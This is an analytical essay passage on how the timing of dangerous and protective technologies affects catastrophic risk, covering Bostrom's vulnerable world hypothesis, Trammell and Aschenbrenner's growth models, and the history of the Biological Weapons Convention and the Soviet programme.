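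Bostrom looks for that cut mainly in political change. His hypothesis applies to a world in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", where states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally and no dependable mechanism makes countries cooperate. The condition also includes a wide range of human motives, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. A world that left this condition could survive an open vulnerability indefinitely. One of his illustrations is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings and officers investigate anything suspicious.

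Such a system might bring k close to zero, but the formula includes only catastrophes that the dangerous technology causes. A government could use the same system to make its power permanent. Bostrom acknowledges this risk and says his paper does not settle whether the surveillance would be worth it.

Repression might even raise k above 1. The astronomer Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule helps create people who want to destroy civilisation. His main example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence for the size of such an effect, but a restriction that needs constant surveillance could plausibly make more enemies than one that controls a few rare materials.

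### Windows that never open

At the other extreme, a restriction might keep the dangerous capability from ever arriving, as Joy hoped, but only if it holds for ever. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Sandberg discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible unless research effectively stops. Sandberg reviews past attempts to ban or control technologies and finds that none worked completely. They worked best where the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, where few people wanted it, or where one authority could make and enforce the decision.

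The model can be used to estimate roughly how reliable a permanent ban has to be. In the earlier example, the window lasts ten years and the risk is 1 per cent a year. If a ban delays protection by ten years and then collapses on the day the danger would have arrived without it, the chance of catastrophe rises from 9.5 to 18.1 per cent. Assuming the ban otherwise holds for ever, it lowers the overall risk if its chance of holding is better than about 48 per cent. But if it has ended protective research for good, a collapse leaves a window that never closes, and the ban needs a better than 90 per cent chance of holding. A ban is therefore much less risky if defensive research continues.

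Even an effective ban can do more harm than good. Bostrom argues that stopping technological development in general would itself be a catastrophe, because it would leave humanity permanently stagnant. He thinks giving up particular lines of work is more promising. His example is the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could make it easier to produce bomb material in small, inconspicuous plants. In his view, slightly cheaper nuclear energy could hardly make up for that risk.

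### State risk and transition risk

The exposure formula describes a risk that grows with time, but some risks arise only once. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a particular condition and accumulates for as long as that condition lasts. If nobody can deflect asteroids, for example, a large one is more likely to strike the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, which Bostrom also calls a step risk, comes from moving into a new condition.

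The first test of an atomic bomb carried a transition risk. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the Manhattan Project's physicists, wondered whether the heat of the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the test in 1945 confirmed them. In his 2019 paper Bostrom imagines that the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and that another ten years of study would have settled the question. Waiting would have removed that risk, since nobody would have gone ahead if the study had shown that the atmosphere would ignite. It would also have meant ten more years in which Nazi Germany might build a bomb first.

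If those two disasters were equally bad, the wait would be worthwhile only if the chance of a German monopoly was below about 0.1 per cent a year, because ten years at that rate add up to 1 per cent. But the end of all life would be worse than a Nazi monopoly. If the project's leaders had counted the monopoly as a tenth as bad, the threshold would have been about 1 per cent a year. They would probably have thought the German threat greater than that, and Bostrom suggests they might well have gone ahead.

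The same reasoning gives a general formula for the break-even delay. Let p₀ be the transition risk if people go ahead now, p₁ the risk if they wait, and r the yearly background risk that continues while they wait. Going ahead now gives a survival chance of 1 − p₀. Waiting D years gives e^(−rD)(1 − p₁), because people first have to survive the wait. Setting the two equal and solving for D gives

D = (1/r) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

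Suppose waiting reduces the transition risk from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. The break-even delay is the natural logarithm of 0.92/0.90, about 0.022, divided by the annual background risk. That is about 22 years if the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and about 2.2 years if it is 1 per cent. A five-year wait would therefore lower the total risk from 10 per cent to 8.5 per cent at the lower background rate, but raise it to 12.5 per cent at the higher one.

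The calculation assumes that the new technology would end the background risk. If it would only halve that risk, each year of waiting adds half as much avoidable exposure, and the break-even delays double to about 44 years and 4.4 years. If the technology would leave the background risk unchanged, waiting adds no avoidable exposure. Opponents of a delay therefore have to show that the technology would reduce the dangers the world already faces, not only that those dangers exist.

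In his 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, sooner or later, but that having it early would speed up work on defences and shorten the period of vulnerability to nanotechnology. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. In the formula, if the danger is the same whenever people face it, p₁ equals p₀ and the break-even delay is zero. If extra time would make the transition safer, p₁ is lower than p₀ and some delay is worthwhile. Sandberg describes a later version of this argument, which favours a "cautious but speedy" approach to AI, and says that researchers still dispute it. Economic models of the pace of progress examine the same trade-off in more detail.

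Which harms count as background risk also depends on one's values. In a note to his 2019 paper, Bostrom points out that people are continually dying of old age. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive, and thinks new technology could save them, will consider every year of delay a serious harm even if no catastrophe is expected. The same delay will matter much less to someone concerned only with humanity's long-term survival.

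### Moving the two dates separately

Policy can delay a dangerous technology without also delaying protection against it. In 2002, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, for instance, he wanted more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and wanted to delay the development of biological weapons as much as possible.

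In the model, this means delaying the danger (a positive a) and bringing protection forward (a negative b). Bringing protection forward by five years halves the ten-year window and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 9.5 per cent to 4.9 per cent, without any restriction. Delaying the danger by five years as well would eliminate the window. Bostrom considered advances neutral for security if they help attackers and defenders equally, unless responsible countries make them and so gain a lead over potential enemies.

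Sandberg takes his definition of differential technology development from a 2022 paper he co-wrote with Sandbrink and others. The idea is to change the relative timing of technologies so that one can reduce another's risks. He distinguishes safety technologies, which modify the dangerous technology itself; defensive technologies, which protect people without changing it; and substitutes, which do the same job with less risk. Substitutes weaken demand for the dangerous technology, so they may delay its arrival or keep it out of wide use without a ban.

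Sandberg's example of a safety technology also shows that the window closes only when the technology works in practice, which can be years after its invention. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, electronic locks intended to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg notes that resentment in the armed forces delayed their adoption for years, and that officers may have set the codes to all zeros, which would have made the locks ineffective.

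Speeding up protective work has a practical advantage over slowing down dangerous work. If twenty laboratories could each release something dangerous, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance that at least one will is about 64 per cent. Bostrom and Sandberg call this the "unilateralist's curse", and it means that restraint works only if nearly everyone takes part. Sandberg points out that the same effect helps protective work, because one willing funder can be enough to start a project. That funder may not be able to finish it, however. Sandberg credits the Manhattan and Apollo projects with speeding up their technologies by a decade or more, but both used a noticeable fraction of a superpower's budget. He finds solar power a more encouraging precedent, since the price of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number sold.

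Sandberg's clearest example of the strategy is encryption that can resist quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use when he was writing, so researchers set out to replace it before anyone could build such a computer. The danger was specific and foreseeable, and researchers could work on the defence without building the machine. Even so, the new encryption must be in use well before the machine exists to give complete protection, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them later.

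### Why the dates are hard to separate

Few cases are this simple, because a rule against dual-use research may hold back defenders more than attackers. Sandberg argues that decades of drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research into recreational drugs, while criminals kept inventing new drugs and new ways to make and smuggle them. His explanation is that scientists work openly, depend on funding and generally obey the law, whereas criminals are already breaking it. If the same happened with a dangerous technology, b would be large and a close to zero, as Reynolds feared.

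People also have trouble telling in advance which technologies are dangerous. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers later translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber. Experts can also miss a danger. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a former teacher of physics and chemistry, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen observes that before anyone understood nuclear physics, it would have seemed absurd that pushing two lumps of inert metal together could destroy a city.

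Timing makes the problem worse. According to the Collingridge dilemma, which Sandberg cites, people seldom know enough about a technology's effects when it is new and easiest to change. By the time they do, it has become hard to change.

Sandberg accepts that forecasts are often unreliable, but thinks some dangers are much easier to foresee than others. Long before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. The danger of experiments that make a disease more transmissible is equally obvious. Forecasts are also more reliable when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. This is a reason to restrict only work with an obvious danger, rather than try to sort a whole field into good and bad research.

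Ćirković is more optimistic. He proposes mapping possible technologies and the links between them, so that researchers can identify the most dangerous inventions and avoid making them. To those who call the task impossibly complex, he replies that people have often wrongly declared things impossible, as Orville Wright did when he said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. But Wright was a leading expert who failed to foresee how aviation would develop, so his mistake gives little reason to trust a map of technologies that nobody has invented. The map would also help anyone who wanted to build the dangerous ones. Bostrom notes more generally that risk assessment can itself increase risk by spreading dangerous information.

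Protective technology also needs funding. Nielsen argues that markets supply too little safety because much of it is a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they pay for it. He mentions taxes on harmful side effects as one remedy, but considers the wider problem of making markets favour protective technology unsolved. Unless governments or charities make up the shortfall, a policy meant to bring the closing date forward may only delay the opening date, which would still shorten the window, but by less than the policy's supporters expect.

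Bostrom does not think differential development is enough where attackers keep their advantage even once the technology is mature, though it can still delay the danger. He rejects the common excuse that someone else would make a dangerous discovery anyway, because each scientist's work has some effect on when it is made. At a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, one month's less exposure reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points, which matters a great deal if the catastrophe would kill billions.

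### Estimates and guesses

The delays are the easiest quantities in the model to estimate, but even they are uncertain. A legislator knows how long a moratorium will last, but not how far it will move either date, because some work continues in secret or abroad and some was waiting on other discoveries anyway. Inspectors can make a reasonable estimate of how much a rule holds back a danger that depends on scarce materials or large plants. If protection means improving an existing product, past rates of progress give some guide to when it will be good enough, but if it needs a discovery that nobody has made, any value for b is a guess.

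The length of the window is harder to estimate because it is the difference between two forecasts. If the danger is expected in 2030 and protection in 2040, and each could come five years early or late, the window could last anywhere from zero to twenty years.

For unprecedented catastrophes, the hazard rate is mostly a matter of judgement. Scholars disagree even about nuclear war, which they have studied for decades. Bostrom cites an estimate by Lundgren that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding it, which implies a hazard rate of at least 1.7 per cent a year over a Cold War of about forty years. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, thought the probability had always been very low. The historical record does not settle the disagreement, because the seventy-three years without a nuclear war when Bostrom wrote rule out only rates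 above about 4 per cent a year at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Estimates of transition risks can look more precise, because scientists can sometimes calculate these risks. In 1954 American physicists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom calls it lucky that physicists made their error in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

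Natural background risks are better known, and they are small. If humans have survived for 200,000 years, the yearly chance of a natural disaster that would wipe them out is probably below about 0.0015 per cent. Bostrom cautions that this record may make the world look safer than it is, because nobody would be here to count the years if such a disaster had already happened. Taken at face value, though, a rate that low means that in the example where waiting reduces a transition risk from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, the delay would break even at well over a thousand years. Natural disasters therefore give almost no reason to hurry, and the case for haste has to rest on human-made dangers, whose rates are much harder to measure.

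## Does faster progress reduce total risk?

Reynolds wrote about one field at a time, but economists have asked whether developing all technology faster makes a catastrophe more or less likely, if some inventions put civilisation at risk. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, suggested that the risk might rise and then fall as an economy grows, and that humanity might be living in the dangerous period. He later revised the paper with Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). They define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, and conclude that people who want to avoid one should typically want faster technological development.

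### Less time at each level

Their simplest model leaves out money and politics. The hazard rate h depends only on the level of technology, A, which keeps rising. Each level combines dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, with protections, such as vaccines. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 1 − e^(−X), where X is the cumulative hazard, the yearly rate added up over all future time:

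X = ∫ h(A) dt

If technology advances at speed v, it takes dA/v years to cross a small interval dA. The same total is therefore

X = ∫ [h(A)/v] dA

Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so halves the sum of the yearly risks. A dangerous period that lasts 50 years, with a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, carries a total risk of 9.5 per cent. If faster progress shortens the period to 25 years, the total risk falls to 4.9 per cent.

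This holds even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. Speeding up then raises the hazard rate in the short run, but civilisation would have reached those levels anyway and now leaves them sooner. Stopping permanently would avoid them, but the hazard of the present level would continue for ever and make an eventual catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

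The argument assumes that technology eventually makes the world very safe. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, or falls too slowly, the total hazard over time (X) is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration can't raise the risk any further in that case, which is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that acceleration lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged.

It can still change the date, however. As they acknowledge, a civilisation that stopped at a fairly safe level might last a very long time before a catastrophe, while one that hurried on to a permanently dangerous level might not. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a similarly pessimistic hazard rate in part of its numerical work, with the rate rising by the same amount each time consumption doubles. Someone who shares Joy's belief that protection will never arrive can therefore accept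 the mathematics and still prefer to go slowly.

### When haste adds to the danger

Some risks, which the previous section called transition risk, come from developing a technology rather than from having it. To include them, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on speed raised to a power z. Multiplying the speed by s multiplies the yearly hazard by s^z but divides the time by s, so the cumulative hazard is multiplied by s^(z−1). The table shows the effect of crossing the same dangerous stretch of development in 25 years instead of 50.

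| z | Yearly hazard at double speed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 18.1% |

When z is 0, the danger comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals, and faster research doesn't increase it. When z is 1, each new invention carries a fixed risk regardless of the pace. Doubling the pace doubles the number of risky experiments each year, but the total number stays the same. The economist Charles Jones made this assumption in a "Russian roulette" model of research, in which society can reduce the risk only by leaving some experiments undone or making them safer. When z is 2, a faster pace makes each invention more dangerous, perhaps because engineers skip tests or inspectors can't keep up.

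Real progress probably involves several of these at once. Suppose the yearly hazard is h + ks², where h comes from existing technology, k from haste, and s is the speed relative to today's. Over a stretch that would take T years at the present speed, the cumulative hazard is

X = T(h/s + ks)

which is smallest when s = √(h/k). Take the 50-year stretch again, with a total hazard of 0.2 per cent a year at the present speed. If existing technology accounts for 0.15 points of that and haste for 0.05, the safest speed is about 1.7 times the present one, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 9.5 to 8.3 per cent. If the two figures are the other way round, the safest speed is about 58 per cent of the present one, and doubling the pace would raise the risk to 15 per cent. Whether to speed up or slow down thus depends on which source of danger is larger today, and nobody has measured either of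 them.

In the later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) similarly conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate may be finite if hazard rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, but it remains positive as long as existing technology poses any risk.

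A positive safest rate of progress rules out only a permanent stop. In the second example above, the safest rate is positive but 42 per cent below the present pace. That doesn't support the conclusion of 2PM, a business site, that caution belongs in steering, "not in braking".

### Wealth and safety

The first argument for speed gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will ever be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one based on how people's priorities change as they grow richer. Aschenbrenner explained in a 2020 essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), that richer people value staying alive more, so a faster-growing society will shift resources to safety sooner.

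James Pethokoukis, in Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, presents the paper as a version of a broader case for growth. He cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who objected that people who need to know how everything will turn out before they act can't act at all. Pethokoukis adds that rich, well-governed countries can do without perfect foresight because they can put money and expertise into problems as they appear. This is a good argument about floods and most epidemics, because survivors can learn from one disaster and prepare for the next, but it is much weaker for extinction, which would leave no survivors.

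The formal model avoids this weakness, because its planner pays for safety before the catastrophe. Society could consume everything its technology makes possible, A, but chooses to consume only a fraction x. It gives up the rest for safety, either by banning risky ways of producing things or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

h = cA^α x^β

where c is a constant. The exponent α measures how fast the danger grows with technology if x stays the same, and β measures how strongly the hazard responds to changes in x. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, so technology by itself always makes the world more dangerous. They also assume that β is greater than α. This means that a society could lower the hazard by keeping consumption constant and spending all the gains from growth on safety. If it could not, only an endless fall in consumption would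 save it, and they regard that as the destruction of civilisation by other means.

A planner then chooses x at each date to maximise expected welfare, giving less weight to later years. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth more to them than extra safety, so x stays at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists use to describe pollution rising and then falling as countries grow richer.

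The hazard falls fast enough to allow long-term survival only if another quantity, γ, is greater than 1. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ equals 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of welfare however rich they are, and when γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero. If it is 1, the hazard falls towards zero, but too slowly for long-term survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that γ is above 1, and use 1.5 in their main illustration.

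In that illustration, technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the present hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard rate starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance that humanity never destroys itself is about 65 per cent. A sudden leap equal to ten years of progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. The leap removes about 0.011 from a cumulative hazard of about 0.43, so a safety measure that lowered the hazard rate by less than 3 per cent at every future date would have the same effect.

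The illustration also shows how much the result depends on the distant future. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, an online discussion, one commenter argued that stagnation might be better than continuing if risk is low now but civilisation has to climb a high "risk mountain" to reach safety. In the model, stagnation always leads to more cumulative risk eventually. But a rough calculation from the same parameters suggests that freezing technology today would carry less cumulative risk than continued growth for about the first 250 years. Someone concerned mainly with the next few generations would find little safety reason here to favour speed.

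### Would a richer society make the right choices?

This model assumes a planner who faces no rivals, elections or lobbyists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out the consumption that people forgo because of regulation and much work that also has other aims. Even so, the effort is probably much too small. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh reports calculations by Jones about the threat from AI. In some of them, spending 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing that threat is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing, and in Jones's baseline case the figure is above 8 per cent.

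Leigh attributes the shortfall to incentives. Like Nielsen, he regards safety as a public good, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others. Future generations would benefit most, but they can't vote or pay. Companies and governments profit or gain a strategic advantage by developing dangerous capabilities. Growth does not obviously remove any of these incentives.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, raised a related objection to the 2019 draft in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that governments may pay for war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however much their citizens consume. If so, they might spend greater wealth on more weapons. Currie's draft thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), is a little more hopeful. In one of its models, competitors eventually stop racing once they are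 rich enough, as long as the race itself raises consumption. The outcome is still often worse than the one a single planner would choose.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that real policy may be far from optimal, but they argue that slowing technology reduces total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to slow down. Yet such a failure is plausible, because rivalry between states has lasted for a very long time and the public-goods problem that Leigh describes is worst when the public includes everyone alive and everyone yet to be born.

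Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that good policy can make faster progress less dangerous. When faster experiments raise the hazard, the planner gives up more consumption for safety. Once the planner has started making such sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as z is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), whereas without policy z has to be below 1. But this result depends on one safety measure covering several experiments at once. Monitoring waste water for new diseases does this, because it costs the same however many laboratories might cause an outbreak, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own. They say that their model is "in no sense a thorough study" of the matter. The looser condition also applies only after society starts giving up consumption for safety, which in their main illustration happens 25 years from now.

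### Drawing many balls at once

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a wise planner. It starts from Bostrom's urn of inventions and assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote in the urn. For example, cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or a stronger human immune system might make bioterrorism harmless. Under that assumption, progress is dangerous only if a black ball comes out before its antidote.

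The essay recommends drawing many balls at a time, so that a danger and its antidote are more likely to appear together. This does make it more likely, but the effect is small unless each handful is a large part of the urn. Suppose there are 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote. Drawing them one at a time gives a 50 per cent chance that the antidote comes before the black ball. Drawing ten at a time gives a 54.5 per cent chance that it comes before the black ball or in the same handful.

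The essay's second recommendation is to invent faster, which shortens any window of vulnerability that opens. This follows the same reasoning as Reynolds's "the slower the longer", and it is correct if everything speeds up in proportion. The essay calls acceleration a form of differential development because it brings distant inventions forward by more years than near ones.

The assumption about antidotes is harder to defend. The essay argues that black balls are so rare, at most about one in 500 million, that the white ones almost certainly include an antidote to each. But the number of harmless inventions is weak evidence that any of them would stop a particular weapon. For example, millions of improvements to bicycles and kitchen equipment would not help against a nuclear bomb.

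The essay is more persuasive about regulation. It grants that holding back "black balls", technologies that could destroy civilization, until defenses against them arrive would be ideal, but it expects governments to restrict many technologies at once, including some of those defenses. Its example is enriching uranium with lasers, which Bostrom had suggested giving up. A ban would probably stop companies such as GE and Hitachi, which would use the method for nuclear power, while North Korea might ignore it. The essay still accepts that moderate international controls have restrained nuclear weapons, and it objects most strongly to a world government with the power to watch everyone.

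### Restricting one line of work

The discussion so far assumes that the pace of all technology changes together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that their basic result does not apply when some technologies advance and others do not. They suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace of technology.

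They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. The hazard rate is the product of two terms, one for dangerous technology and one for protection. The first grows with time as (1 + t)^k, while the second falls as (1 + t)^(−2), at a pace that technology does not affect. Their product is (1 + t)^(k−2), and its sum over all future time is finite only if k is below 1. Accelerating technology by raising k from 0.5 to 1.5 therefore reduces the chance of long-term survival from above zero to zero. The protective term could represent laws, international agreements or habits of caution, if these take the same number of years to develop however fast technology advances.

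Protection of this kind strengthens the commenter's case for waiting at the foot of the mountain. Suppose the dangerous stretch still takes 50 years and its hazard would start at 0.2 per cent a year if entered today, but safety work halves that hazard every 20 years, counting from today. Entering now carries a total risk of 4.6 per cent. Waiting 20 years first, at a background hazard of 0.02 per cent a year, lowers the total to 2.7 per cent. Pausing after entry would be a mistake, however, because it would extend the exposure. Going through the stretch in 25 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk from 4.6 to 3.3 per cent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes the value of delay in AI depend on a similar unknown, the productivity of safety research.

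Restricting only one dangerous line of work removes part of the hazard and may hardly affect the general pace of progress. Suppose the work accounts for a fifth of the hazard in the original 50-year stretch, so that banning it reduces the rate from 0.2 to 0.16 per cent a year. If the ban also slows other research so that the stretch takes 55 years, the chance of catastrophe still falls, from 9.5 to 8.4 per cent. The ban would increase that chance only if the stretch grew beyond 62.5 years. A restriction that removes a fraction f of the hazard can lengthen the stretch by a factor of up to 1/(1 − f) without increasing the total risk.

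Few bans on a single line of research would slow all technology by that much. The danger is greater if the banned research is a major source of protection or if many other fields depend on it. A ban that laboratories obeyed but weapon-makers ignored would be worse still, because f would be close to zero.

Pethokoukis skips this comparison when he moves from the paper to the warning that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". Restricting AI might slow technology generally if enough other research depends on it, but he would need to show that, and also that the delay would add more risk than the restriction removes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more careful. They say their results are not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, and that growth lowers risk in their model partly by making regulation strict sooner. They would support measures to reduce risk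 today that are sufficiently targeted and slow general progress only a little.

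## The ban on biological weapons

In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, governments agreed to give up a whole class of weapons. This was something like the relinquishment Joy proposed, and he cited it as an encouraging precedent. Reynolds and Kopel answered in July 2000 that the treaty had "exactly the opposite result" from the one its sponsors intended. Before the ban, they wrote, the American and Soviet programmes had advanced more or less together, and neither government gave its own much priority. They argued that the Soviet Union could hope for a decisive advantage after the ban because the Americans were likely to comply, so it created a new organisation, Biopreparat, and drastically increased its research on deadly diseases. They added that quite a few smaller countries also increased their efforts, but they named none.

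This argument is about cheating. Even if it is correct, it gives little support to the window argument, which holds only if the ban also delayed vaccines, drugs and detectors.

### What the treaty forbids

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defence, and by the end of 1972 the army had destroyed its stockpiles. Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty to ban them. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of such weapons.

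Under Article I, countries promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins unless disease prevention, protection or another peaceful purpose justifies both the kind and the amount. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to spread these agents for hostile purposes. The ban on the agents themselves is not absolute, as the ICRC explains in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, for instance, but not tons of it.

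The British draft had also contained a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The treaty therefore let scientists go on studying dangerous germs to defend against them, and because it had no inspections, a government could break it with little risk of discovery.

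### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, about four months before the treaty opened for signature, its Central Committee approved a massive expansion. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the new programme, divided among three ministries and Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian organisation. Seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year if the leadership expected a major war with the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* puts the peak workforce at 25,000 to 32,000. Soviet scientists used new genetic engineering methods to look for strains that could overcome vaccines and antibiotics.

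In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released a large number of anthrax spores, which the wind carried over parts of the city and six villages beyond it. The plant mainly mass-produced germs for weapons, but the army had set it up in the late 1940s, so it was not a result of the ban.

Western governments learned much more in 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. President Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew of it. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the country had run an offensive programme in violation of the treaty. Russia has since withdrawn the admission, and its official position under Vladimir Putin is that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

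### Soviet motives

Reynolds and Kopel are therefore right that the Soviet Union expanded its programme while the United States was giving up its own. They are also right about the late 1960s, when the Soviet programme was so unproductive that, by one participant's account, the military command considered closing it. Zilinskas (2016) reports this in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* and tries to reconstruct why the leadership expanded the programme instead. The relevant Soviet documents remain secret, so much of his account rests on interviews with former Biopreparat staff, who had no part in the decision.

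The treaty can hardly have been the original cause, because the decision came before anyone signed it. The American renunciation of 1969 is a more plausible cause, but the historian Raymond Garthoff found an archive reference to a secret decree of August 1967 that already called for the Soviet Union to match American chemical and biological preparations. Zilinskas also places the Soviet smallpox weapon in the older programme, whereas Reynolds and Kopel present it as a result of the ban.

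Their explanation works only if Soviet leaders believed that the Americans had stopped, and many Soviet officials apparently did not believe it. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. When the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons laboratory in 1972, he complained that the tour was superficial. American intelligence had encouraged the suspicion for a time by using a double agent to send messages about a secret programme that did not exist. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that these messages did not affect the Soviet decision.

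Fear of falling behind would have given the Soviets a reason to expand their program whether or not the Americans had stopped theirs. Another reason was the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov's ambition to rebuild Soviet biology, which decades of official hostility to genetics had badly damaged. He is credited with saying that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The General Staff was inclined to copy any new Western technology and worried about war with China, whose population was far larger.

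Some of the evidence does favour Reynolds and Kopel. Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officers must have known the truth about the American programme. He also lists the prospect of secrecy among the reasons for the decision, since an enemy who didn't know about a weapon could not prepare a defence against it. In 1971 the Soviet government both dropped its opposition to the treaty and approved the expansion. Some leaders may well have seen the ban as an opportunity, but they had several other reasons for their decision.

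It is also unclear what the Soviets would have done if the United States had continued its programme. By closing it as militarily useless, the United States may have strengthened the Soviet generals who thought the same about theirs. An active American programme using genetic engineering would have given Ovchinnikov and his allies a much better argument. Instead of a secret Soviet programme, there would probably have been Soviet and American programmes competing with each other.

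### American defences after 1969

American defences against biological weapons were weak in 1969, which suggests that possessing the weapons was not a good way to develop protection. *Structuring Biodefense* (Okutani, 2007), a history of the American programme, finds that more than 25 years of secret military work had produced an arsenal but few medical defences. Army scientists had developed vaccines against most of the agents they were turning into weapons, but all the vaccines were experimental, and supplies were very small and meant only for soldiers. An official review in November 1969 reported that the country had no system for detecting a biological attack and no prospect of one.

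After the renunciation, the army's medical institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, known as USAMRIID, did most of the defensive research. Its annual funding rose from just over $1 million in 1969 to nearly $20 million in 1987, about a sixfold increase after adjusting for inflation. The institute spent 62 per cent of its money on vaccines and treatments, 29 per cent on how the diseases work and 9 per cent on detection. When the Sverdlovsk accident and other reports pointed to new Soviet weapons, the institute changed its list of diseases accordingly.

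The work was also unclassified. Foreign scientists came to the institute, and its own researchers tested vaccines and treatments in countries where the diseases occurred naturally. Okutani argues that this openness helped, and that the institute improved medical defences without an offensive programme alongside it. None of its experiments required agents as dry aerosols, although the American arsenal had included dry anthrax and tularemia.

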